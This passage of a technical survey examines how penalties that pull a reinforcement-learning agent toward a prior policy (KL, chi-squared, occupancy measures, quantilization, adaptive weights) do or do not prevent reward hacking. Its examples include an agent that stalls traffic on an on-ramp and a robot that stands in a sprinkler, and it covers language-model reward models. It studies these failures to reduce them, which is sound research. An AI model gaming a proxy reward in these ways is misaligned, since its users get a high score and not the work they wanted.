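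If the proxy reward X is heavy-tailed under the prior, a policy can provably have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the prior. Such a policy raises the probability that X exceeds a very large value x to b/x, for a chosen constant b. Each of these outcomes is worth more than x, so they contribute at least b to the average. The divergence is roughly (b/x) · ln(b/(x · P(X > x))), where P is the probability under the prior, and it falls to zero as x grows.

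For example, suppose the chance that the proxy reward exceeds x under the prior is 1/x³, and let b be 10. If a policy's proxy reward exceeds 1,000 in 1% of cases, instead of one in a billion, its average rises by about 15 at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead exceeds 100,000 in 0.01% of cases, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), each change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. In the formula for the tilted prior, a heavy tail makes Z infinite at every pull strength, so no best policy exists.

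If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the prior must earn about the same true reward as the prior. The agent can then earn a very high proxy reward without any real improvement. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" makes this sound more drastic than it is, since the result concerns missing gains and not large losses. Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, training would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the divergence. They think the failure is more likely when designers hold the divergence at a fixed value, because the agent can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme.

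Light tails do not make a proxy safe by themselves. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward rises without limit as the penalty weakens if both V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper limit and the error is independent of the true reward. They add that real errors probably violate independence, and that seemingly reasonable weaker conditions do not suffice. In their counterexample, V follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy is exact except for mediocre outputs, those with V between −1 and 1. There the error averages zero but has a standard deviation of 2. The very highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with lucky errors. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average true reward towards 1, the top of the mediocre range, instead of raising it without limit. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but the better mediocre outputs need less luck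 to reach a high score, so they dominate.)

To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two openly available reward models, which score text to train language models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from its prior and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse cases.

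A bounded proxy reward prevents this failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, for instance, the average reward of a policy 0.02 nats from the prior can differ from the prior's by at most 0.1. But bounding the reward can misrepresent the goal, as it would for a stock-trading agent whose real gains and losses are sometimes huge. A bound also doesn't address the argument of Cohen and colleagues, because their theorem already assumes a score between 0 and 1.

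A different measure of departure from the prior can help where a bound would not suit the task. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order and equals KL divergence in the limit of order 1. Higher orders give more weight to outputs that the agent produces far more often than the prior does. In the example with 1/x³, the order-2 divergence is 11.5 nats for the policy that exceeds 1,000 and 16.1 nats for the one that exceeds 100,000, so the more extreme hack is now further from the prior. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this kind of divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, higher orders also kept the proxy closer to the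 true reward than KL did. However, the limit restricts an agent just as much when it has begun to try a very rare but genuinely better answer.

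## Measuring departure by actions or by situations reached

The penalties described so far mostly compare the agent's actions with the prior's in the same situation. Over a long task, an agent can stay close to the prior in every choice and still end up in situations that the prior rarely reaches.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of setting insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, but the proxy reward prioritises the cost of insulin. One agent chose doses very similar to the prior's, only slightly lower on average, yet the patient's blood sugar was typically far outside the healthy range.

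A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the prior's doses have a standard deviation of 0.1 units, and the agent gives 0.02 units less on average. Each dose is then only 0.02 nats from the prior. If nothing corrected the shortfall, it would reach 4 units after 200 doses, while the random variation in the prior's doses would add up to only about 1.4 units. By then the two distributions of total insulin would be 4 nats apart. (A real controller also responds to rising blood sugar, which slows the drift.)

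### Occupancy measures

An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there over a whole run, with later steps counting for less:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)].

1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the values of μ_π add up to 1. The average reward per step is the sum, over all s and a, of μ_π(s, a) times the reward for s and a. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward under any reward that depends only on situations and actions, including a true reward that nobody has written down.

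Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action probabilities alone, whether KL or one of a broad family of similar divergences, cannot guarantee across all environments that improving the penalised score will not lower true reward. In their counterexample, the agent can move from a good situation to a bad one that it can never leave, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad one. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the probability of making the move at each step is 1% under the prior and 2% under the agent's policy. The KL divergence is then 0.004 nats per decision, but the share of discounted time spent in the bad situation rises from a half to two thirds.

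The proof fixes the penalty first, then picks an environment with a horizon long enough to make it ineffective. In a known environment, designers could compensate with a stronger penalty, because the KL divergence between two occupancy measures is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average divergence per action, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. But a penalty that strong would also discourage harmless changes, such as a slightly lower dose followed by a slightly higher one.

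For a language model that writes a single reply to each prompt, comparing actions and comparing occupancy measures give the same result, because the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. If every token counts as an action, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the per-token divergences. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ once models train on multi-turn conversations or tool use. For KL, they would differ only if the description of the situation left out part of the history, because when it includes the whole history, the randomness of users and tools cancels out of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities.

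### A bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the prior visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the prior. In their traffic simulator, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated when people drive normally. An agent trained on speed learned to stop a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, which let highway traffic flow freely but meant that the cars behind the stopped one never arrived.

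The definition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that never occurs under the prior. It is also lenient, since an agent that exploits a loophole but still does slightly better than the prior does not count as hacking.

Write T(π) and P(π) for a policy's average true and proxy reward per step, and σ_T and σ_P for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the prior. For any policy that keeps to situations and actions the prior visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

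(T(π) − T(π₀))/σ_T ≥ (1/r) · [(P(π) − P(π₀))/σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The left side is the gain in true reward over the prior, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations. The second term is a deduction for departing from the prior. In it, χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, equal to the average of μ_π/μ_π₀ over the agent's visits, minus one. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the variance in one reward that the other does not explain.

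The proof starts by standardising both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the prior. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the prior to the agent's policy can raise the average of this difference by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Rearranging gives the bound.

Designers cannot compute the left side, but they can train an agent to maximise P(π) − α√χ², with α = σ_P√(1 − r²). In the earlier example with a usual act, an improvement and a hack, r is 0.57 and α is 0.27. The best policy under this objective chooses the improvement 95.4% of the time and the hack 4.6%. Its true reward is 1.68, above the bound's guaranteed minimum of 1.44, whereas no KL penalty achieved a true reward above 1.11. With the chi-squared penalty, the factor that multiplies each prior probability grows linearly with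 proxy reward above a cut-off, instead of exponentially, so the hack's very high proxy reward raises its probability much less.

However, computing α requires r, which depends on the true reward. A sample of 100 actions would probably contain no hack, and the proxy and true rewards are identical for the other two actions. The estimated correlation would then be 1, so α would be zero and the agent would hack every time.

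The bound also doesn't always guarantee an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the prior on both rewards but the right side of the bound never rises above zero. For every r, they also construct an environment where maximising the right side leads to the best possible policy. The right side can never exceed √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is 0.27√χ² at r = 0.5 and 0.05√χ² at r = 0.1. So despite the 1/r in front, the largest gain the bound can guarantee for a given χ² shrinks as the proxy gets worse. The bound doesn't cover improvements that require situations the prior never visits.

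### How the distances treat rare actions

In the same example, an agent could shift 9.9 percentage points of probability from the usual act to either the improvement, which would rise from 9.9% to 19.8%, or the hack, which would rise from 0.1% to 10%.

| Distance from the prior | Points go to the improvement | Points go to the hack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.044 | 0.37 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.11 | 9.8 |
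| Total variation | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Largest ratio of new to old probability | 2 | 100 |

Chi-squared divergence penalises the hack about 90 times as much as the improvement, while KL penalises it about 8 times as much. The order-2 Rényi divergence, which Zhang and colleagues used against heavy-tailed rewards, is ln(1 + χ²), so it ranks policies the same way. Chi-squared also penalises rare discoveries heavily. An agent that always made a move with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, like AlphaGo's move 37, would have a chi-squared divergence of 9,999.

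Total variation is the amount of probability that the agent moves, regardless of which actions gain it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely than under the prior. Even a perfect prior therefore does not make such a limit safe. In the example, a limit of 0.05 lets the probability of the hack rise from 0.1% to 5.1% while that of the improvement stays at 9.9%, and the true reward falls from 1.09 to 0.79. Such a limit even allows actions that have zero probability under the prior.

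Quantilization limits the largest ratio between an action's new probability and its probability under the prior. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for cases where a reward omits something its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the prior's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the prior, so expected harm is at most 1/q times the prior's.

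With q at 0.1, the quantilizer in the example chooses the improvement 99% of the time and the hack 1%, for a true reward of 1.93. Its divergence from the prior is 2.3 nats, at which the tilted prior would choose the hack about 41% of the time. But at q = 0.01 the quantilizer's true reward falls to 1.30, and at q = 0.001 it always hacks and gets −5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of this pattern, where adjusting the parameter seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

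*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilization is worthwhile. If the demonstrations are good enough and the proxy overestimates performance, quantilization has a better guarantee than other strategies. If the proxy underestimates performance, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the best guarantee. In a long task, the cap on how much more likely a decision can become must also cover whole runs, because if each of 100 decisions could become twice as likely, a run could become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

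### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio μ_π/μ_π₀ with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish samples of the agent's behaviour from samples of the prior's. For each situation s and action a, it outputs a number d(s, a). Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−d)) over the agent's samples plus the average of log(1 + e^d) over the prior's. The d that minimises this sum is the logarithm of the ratio. For example, if a situation-action pair is ten times as common in the agent's samples as in the prior's, d should be ln 10, or about 2.3.

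Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeatedly collects runs from both policies, updates the discriminator, subtracts (α/√χ²) · e^d from the reward at each step, and updates the agent. Because e^d can become very large, they clip the penalty and exclude the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating χ². Clipping weakens the penalty where the agent departs furthest from the prior, but making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed their results little.

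In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that ORPO agents still did some things the prior never does, which should have incurred an unlimited penalty. They attribute this to too few discriminator updates in each round. Many more updates made the penalty estimate more accurate and reduced such behaviour in the traffic task from 0.038% to 0.018% of the occupancy measure. However, the true reward also fell, from 16.9 to 10.3 on a scale where the prior scores 0.

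### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks.

- **Traffic.** The agent controls some of the cars near an on-ramp. The prior is a clone of a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost. The prior is a clone of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.
- **Insulin.** The prior is a clone of a conventional dosing controller.
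- **Chatbot.** A small reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants in a simple grid, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The prior is a policy trained on the true reward that takes a random action 10% of the time.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best pull strength for each penalty. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

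| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no restraint | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | as for actions | 7.32 |
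| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | as for actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not trained | 8.54 |

(For KL on occupancy in the tomato task, their summary lists 6.86, but their full results include a pull strength that scored 7.32.)

Measuring occupancy helped most in the insulin task. Neither penalty on actions improved on the prior at any strength, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the prior and an agent trained on the true reward. In traffic, penalties on actions already produced most of the improvement. In the pandemic task, the best method applied KL to situations alone and scored −10.24, which still left most of the gap.

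With the chatbot, the only choice is between KL and chi-squared. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, compared the trained models' answers with the prior's. Across five runs, it preferred the chi-squared models' answers 52.0% to 54.0% of the time. For KL, the range was 11.9% to 53.8% because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking.

These results use the best pull strength, which the researchers found by checking the true reward, something a designer would not have. A pull that is too weak or too strong can score much worse. In the insulin task, chi-squared on occupancy scored −47.5 at α = 0.01 but −164.0 at 0.0005 and −113.3 at 0.05. The last figure is surprising because, at that strength, the agent gains nothing under the objective by leaving the prior, which scores −72.6. Errors in training or in the estimated divergence probably caused the drop. A strong pull is therefore less safe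 in practice than in theory.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues ask which true reward would be worst for the agent among all those with correlation r to the proxy. Once standardised, any such reward equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some other quantity that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the prior. In the worst case, this other quantity is lowest where the agent has departed most from the prior. With P now standing for the agent's average standardised proxy reward, its gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is then

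r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

This is the exact worst case, so it is never below the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. Maximising it in the three-action example makes the agent choose the improvement 96.1% of the time and the hack 3.9%, for a true reward of 1.73. The agent still chooses the hack sometimes because the mean, standard deviation and correlation don't determine the true reward. All three would be the same if the usual act, the improvement and the hack were worth 1.06, 1.31 and 12.1, and the "hack" would then be by far the best action.

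In experiments on the same five tasks, this max-min method did far better than ORPO in the worst case, which is the quantity it maximises. In traffic, for instance, its worst-case score was −268, compared with −19,600 for ORPO. But on the true reward, ORPO did better in traffic (16.9 against 12.7), with the tomatoes (6.3 against 4.6) and with the chatbot (8.3 against 5.4), and worse in the other two tasks. The true-reward comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because Liu and colleagues chose ORPO's setting by true reward and their own method's by worst-case score.

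A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This assumption rules out implausible rewards and shows which features the agent could be exploiting. The variant raised the true reward to 16.5 in the traffic task and from 1.25 to 3.65 in the pandemic task. But its advantage in the worst case shrank when the true reward used features that were missing in training.

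### Whether a usable weight exists

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes screening the agent's experience instead of pulling the agent toward a prior. It also tests whether any pull strength α could work, by comparing a frozen prior F, a good policy O trained on the true reward, and a hacking policy H trained on the proxy. Each policy's score is J − αD, where J is its proxy return and D is its distance from F in occupancy. A value of α is usable only if O scores higher than both F and H.

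Since F has no distance from itself, O beats F if J_O − αD_O > J_F, which gives

α < (J_O − J_F)/D_O.

O beats H if J_O − αD_O > J_H − αD_H, or α(D_H − D_O) > J_H − J_O. If the hack is further from the prior than the good policy is, dividing by D_H − D_O gives

α > (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O).

The pull must therefore be weak enough to allow the improvement and strong enough to rule out the hack. If the hack is closer to the prior and earns more proxy reward, no positive α works. (The paper's appendix prints the second condition as an upper limit on α and omits the case of a closer hack, so its percentages are reliable only if the code used the correct inequality.)

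The choice of distance can determine whether such an α exists. In the three-action example, suppose O always chooses the improvement and H always chooses the hack. With KL, α would have to be below 0.39 and above 0.65, which is impossible. With √χ², any α between 0.10 and 0.30 works, including the theoretical value of 0.27.

Opryshko and colleagues ran the test on four gridworlds, with ten training runs each. One of them, Rocks and Diamonds, has a switch that makes worthless rocks appear more valuable than diamonds. Each learned set of action values was turned into two policies. The softmax policy makes an action more likely the higher its value, while the ε-greedy policy takes the best action except for a 5% chance of a random one. The table shows how often a usable α existed.

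| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A usable α existed in 42 of the 160 combinations, and even then its value could differ between runs. According to the researchers, when the good policy is far from the prior, a pull strong enough to suppress the hack also suppresses the improvement.

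The test is less informative about what training would produce, because it ranks only three fixed policies. An agent trained under the penalty might settle on a fourth that is better than the prior but worse than O, or on a milder hack. The result also depends heavily on details of the set-up, as the large differences between softmax and ε-greedy policies show. The choice of prior probably explains part of the contrast with Laidlaw and colleagues' success in their own tomato task. Their prior was a good policy with some random actions mixed in, so it needed little improvement. Opryshko and colleagues used a frozen policy that had learned in a version of the task without the hack and still had much to learn.

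## Setting how strongly the prior pulls

Some pull strength α may allow an improvement while ruling out a hack, but designers have to find it without access to the true reward. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that too strong a pull slows learning. In language models, removing the penalty often leads to meaningless output, according to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026). Designers can fix α in advance, let a rule adjust it during training, or leave the choice to whoever operates the finished policy.

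### A fixed value

Zhou, You and Wang (2025), in *DyDexHandover*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to throw an object with its right hand and catch it with its left. People first steered the right arm by remote control to record throws, and the researchers cloned these into a prior. The throwing policy was then trained to maximise

(1 − ω) · return − ω · KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − ω gives the usual form with α = ω/(1 − ω), so ω = 0.2 corresponds to α = 0.25. The KL divergence here is in the prior-to-policy order. For bell curves, the pull on the agent's mean is then inversely proportional to the agent's own variance and not to the prior's. An overconfident prior therefore does not create the enormous pulls that Rudner and colleagues found, but the pull grows as the agent's throws become more consistent.

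To stop the robot from passing the object directly from one hand to the other, the researchers had already penalised bringing the hands close together and ended any attempt in which the gap fell below 10 centimetres. With no pull from the prior, the robot reached the highest success rate in training of all the weights they tried, but they still call its throws unnatural. Success in training fell as ω rose.

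They settled on ω = 0.2. In the final tests, the robot trained without a pull succeeded on 97% of throws with familiar objects and 53% with nine unfamiliar ones. With the pull, it succeeded on 99% and 75%. Anyone choosing ω by success in training would have chosen zero, because the pull's advantage showed only in the look of the throws and the results on new objects, neither of which was part of the training reward. The tests on unfamiliar objects compared only ω = 0 and ω = 0.2, so a slightly different weight might have done better still.

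A fixed value also has to be tuned again for each task, with one training run per candidate. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, found with one algorithm that the best weight on the prior was 0.25 for simulated humanoids and 0.5 for a simulated robot arm. With a second algorithm, which adds return and closeness to the prior together, none of the weights they tried on the humanoids did better than ignoring the prior. They attributed this to the different scales of the two terms, which meant that they would have had to search more finely between 0 and 0.25.

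### A limit on divergence that adjusts α

Designers who find it easier to say how far the agent may go than how much a nat should cost can set a limit ε on the divergence and let training find α. After each update, the algorithm measures the current divergence D and changes α according to

α ← max(0, α + step size · (D − ε)).

In the earlier example with a usual act, an improvement and a hack, suppose ε is 0.20 nats. At α = 0.5 the divergence is 3.96 nats, so α rises. At α = 2 it is 0.022 nats, so α falls. It settles at 1, where the divergence equals the limit. The rule adjusts α without using reward, so a high proxy reward cannot loosen the limit. But ε still has to be guessed, and the rule does not distinguish divergence toward the improvement from divergence toward the hack.

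*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) compared a limit on the agent's departure from the prior with a fixed penalty weight α. The comparison started from BEAR, an existing algorithm that learns from a fixed log and measures departure by maximum mean discrepancy. This measure compares the similarity between the agent's actions and the prior's with the similarity among each one's own actions. At the recommended limit, α rose throughout training because the agent almost never stayed within the limit, so BEAR was in effect applying a penalty with a large α.

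The penalty weight α, which sets how strongly the prior pulls, keeps growing if the divergence limit is smaller than the smallest divergence the agent can achieve. For example, if the agent's network can get no closer to the prior than 0.05 and the limit is 0.02, every update adds at least 0.03 times the step size to α. The strength of the pull then depends on how long training lasts.

The researchers tuned both versions on four simulated walking tasks with five logs each, trying five limits for one version and five fixed values of α for the other. Both usually far outperformed the partly trained policy that had produced the logs with added noise. The fixed α had a modest but consistent advantage and is simpler, so they used it from then on. The unmet limit is the most likely explanation for this advantage, but they observed it at the recommended setting and did not test whether it caused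 the difference between the tuned versions. They also chose every setting by running the trained policies in the task environment, which a designer with only a log could not do. The result is a good reason to check whether α settles, but not to avoid limits altogether.

### A threshold on return

Abdolmaleki and colleagues let return decide. They choose a threshold c and update the weight on the prior by

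ω ← ω − step size · (average estimated return − c),

keeping it between 0 and 1. While return is below c, the weight on the prior rises. Once return is above c, it falls, and the agent increasingly optimises for return alone. This makes sense for an agent that starts from random behaviour, because copying a competent prior is at first the fastest way to earn more. The researchers set c according to the return that pure imitation achieves on the task.

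The rule was tested on three humanoid tasks, where the prior was a mediocre policy for standing up, and on two robot-arm tasks, where the prior was a policy already trained for the task. On all five, the agent achieved a higher return than pure imitation. It learned about as fast as an imitator and much faster than an agent without a prior. Learning the weight took one training run, instead of one for each fixed weight to be tried. The paper does not claim that the learned weight beat the best fixed one.

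However, the rule is dangerous when the reward is flawed. A limit on divergence pulls the agent back when it strays from the prior, but a threshold on return amplifies any shift towards or away from the hack. In the three-action example, the prior earns an average proxy reward of 1.10. If c is 1.10, any shift towards the hack raises the return above the threshold. The pull then weakens, the agent hacks more and the return rises further, until the agent always hacks and earns a true reward of −5. Raising c to 1.40, the proxy reward at α = 1, does not produce a stable compromise there. If the return is slightly above 1.40, the pull fades to nothing, and if it is slightly below, the pull grows until the agent only copies the prior.

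If the prior in CoastRunners were cloned from human players and c were set to their average score, the rule would release the agent from the prior just as the agent discovered the lagoon, because circling there scores higher than the human players do.

How an algorithm combines the two goals also matters. Adding them, as the second of the researchers' algorithms does, leads to the tilted prior, with α = ω/(1 − ω). Their own algorithm, DiME, works out an improved policy for each goal, then fits the agent to a mixture of them. In its simplest form, the mixture is (1 − ω) · q + ω · π₀, where q is the agent's current policy tilted towards higher return. The weight ω is easier to choose here because it means the same thing whatever the scale of the rewards. However, making an action rare under the prior does very little to stop the agent from choosing it often. In the three-action example, with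 ω = 0.5 and a tilt of exp(reward) in each round, repeated rounds bring the hack's probability to 49%, compared with 4.5% for the tilted prior at the same ω.

### Pulling harder when the score is high

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, used the opposite rule. They trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on automatic scores, such as how accurately a program could read the text in its pictures. For each picture, they multiplied α by its score, which lies between 0 and 1, so the pull toward the original model grows with the score. They reason that a model exploits loopholes in the scoring mainly late in training, when scores are already high.

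They checked for reward hacking on a separate set of prompts, using measures not used in training. One was ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences. The table shows results for the task of drawing legible text.

| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 |
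| Method of Zhu and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.87 |

DiffusionNFT, an earlier training method, produced the most accurate text but much worse pictures, often with uniform backgrounds or blurred areas around the text. Zhu and colleagues' new method avoided this, but so did Flow-GRPO, another earlier method, when used with an ordinary penalty. Flow-GRPO matched the new method's text accuracy and had a slightly higher ImageReward. Zhu and colleagues say their method's advantage over Flow-GRPO is that it learns much faster.

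The results also do not show that adjusting α by score reduces hacking. Since the score is never above 1, the adjusted pull is never stronger than the fixed one it replaces. When the researchers compared the two, the adjusted version made faster progress with little loss of quality, which supports using it for speed. Like every rule based on the proxy, it holds back a genuinely better picture with a high score as firmly as a hack with the same score.

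### Schedules and moving references

A simpler way to change α over time is to fix a schedule in advance, usually one that starts strong and weakens. For a single decision, if training keeps up with the schedule, the final policy depends only on the final α. In the three-action example, an agent trained while α falls from 2 to 1 ends up choosing the hack 4.5% of the time, the same as if α had been 1 throughout. If α falls to zero, the agent ends up choosing the hack every time. A pull that fades to zero can help early in learning, but it gives no lasting protection against a flawed reward. To choose a good schedule, designers need to know roughly when the prior will stop being useful and how much pull the reward's flaws will still require after that.

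Resetting the reference to the agent's latest policy also weakens the pull, even though α stays the same. The first round of training multiplies the prior's probabilities by exp(reward/α). If the result becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies them by the same factor again. After k rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round with a strength of α/k. Four rounds at α = 2 are equivalent to one round at α = 0.5, which raises the hack's probability from 0.7% to 64.6%.

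*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence on language models. The proxy reward roughly matched the formula's prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with one long round. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and the researchers think the difference comes from the path training takes. So resets may be less harmful in practice than the calculation suggests.

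Zhu and colleagues use two references to get the benefits of a moving one while limiting drift. One follows the agent and keeps the training signal accurate. The other stays fixed at the original model, and the adjustable penalty measures how far the agent departs from it. When the moving reference followed the agent quickly, the text score rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the pictures collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. For the fixed reference, they used a version of the original model steered to follow prompts more closely, because a strong pull towards the raw model would have lowered the quality of the pictures.

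Some priors are meant to improve together with the agent. Serra-Gomez and colleagues take theirs from a planner, which tries out many action sequences in a learned model of the environment and shifts towards those that score best. The agent's policy supplies candidate sequences to the planner, and the planner's choices become the prior for the policy. With α at zero, the prior has no effect and the policy maximises its own value estimates. With a very large α, the policy only copies the planner. With intermediate values, the agent learned faster and ended up performing better than at either extreme, and it succeeded in some environments where the extremes failed. Planner outputs stored earlier in training soon go out of date, so the researchers train a separate network to summarise them and use that as the prior. These results are evidence about learning speed, not about preventing reward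 hacking, because the planner optimises the same reward as the agent and would lead it to the same hacks.

### The same choice helps on one task and hurts on another

Offline knowledge can serve as a starting point, a reference or extra data. Ma and colleagues tested each of these uses by switching it on and off while leaving the other two unchanged. Each use helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so no single setting works well enough everywhere. The tests covered 21 combinations of simulated task and recorded dataset, with tasks ranging from opening a door with a robot hand to walking and navigating a maze.

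| Job under test | Trained starting point | Penalty on value estimates | Recordings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | on or off | off | on |
| Reference | on | on or off | off |
| Reference | on | on or off | on |
| Extra data | on | off | on or off |
| Extra data | on | on | on or off |

The reversals appeared in all five comparisons. The settings also interacted, so whether the penalty helped could depend on whether the agent kept the recordings, and vice versa. Tuning the three jobs one at a time may therefore miss the best overall combination.

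Ma and colleagues conclude that every setting is a bet, because a prior is valid only in some situations, the agent cannot know in advance which ones, and those situations change as it gains experience. They want researchers to work on diagnosis instead of looking for the best method on a benchmark. Before training, designers would estimate how well the prior fits the task, for example by comparing the quality of the offline policy with that of the data. During training, they would monitor whether the value estimates are still accurate, whether the recordings still resemble what the agent encounters, and whether the reference is still useful. The pull would then weaken in response to this evidence rather than on a fixed schedule.

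One objection is that this is ordinary engineering, since practitioners already tune such settings for each project. The researchers reply that separate fields have been rediscovering the same problem, that many of the decisions are between algorithms rather than values on a scale, and that a setting that was right at the start may be wrong later. The last point is the strongest, because tuning a constant cannot solve it.

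One argument that better priors will not remove the problem is that designers use reinforcement learning precisely because the prior does not fully solve the task, so improvement has to lead beyond the region where the prior is reliable. Larger models alone also seem insufficient. Large pretrained robot models do forget surprisingly little when they learn new tasks, but the recipe that achieved this combined a large model, a method that changes few of its parameters, and training on the model's own fresh experience, and it collapsed when any one of these was missing.

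Ma and colleagues respond to critics who might also prefer better benchmarks by arguing that a benchmark can show which method tends to work under given conditions, but not whether a particular project meets those conditions. To the remaining objection, that deep reinforcement learning is too opaque to diagnose, they answer that designers only need to know whether the prior still helps. Designers can judge that from performance trends, overlap between datasets and prediction accuracy, without understanding the network.

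This last answer is less convincing when the reward is flawed. Performance in training is measured by proxy reward, so if the agent finds a hack, the rising reward would suggest that it has outgrown its prior. The researchers mention monitors that warn when a learned reward model is becoming unreliable, and a diagnosis would need something similar. Their experiments give stronger evidence for the problem than for the solution. They switched jobs fully on or off, which does not show that an intermediate setting would fail, and they did not test whether a diagnosis made in advance would have led to the right option for each task.

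### A dial for the finished policy

If nobody can determine α before deployment, the user can instead adjust the prior's strength after training. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2022) presents LION, a method designed for industrial controllers, where engineers often have a log of past operation but cannot try out new policies on the real system. LION trains one policy that takes a user-adjustable setting λ as an extra input. At λ = 0 the policy imitates the old controller, and at λ = 1 it only maximises estimated return.

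Training begins with a clone of the old controller and several models that predict how the system will respond to an action. The algorithm then picks a recorded situation and a random λ, and lets the policy act in a simulated run. At every step it uses the lowest reward that any of the models predicts, as a precaution against errors in a single one. The policy learns to maximise the discounted sum of

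λ · predicted reward − (1 − λ) · squared distance from the clone's action.

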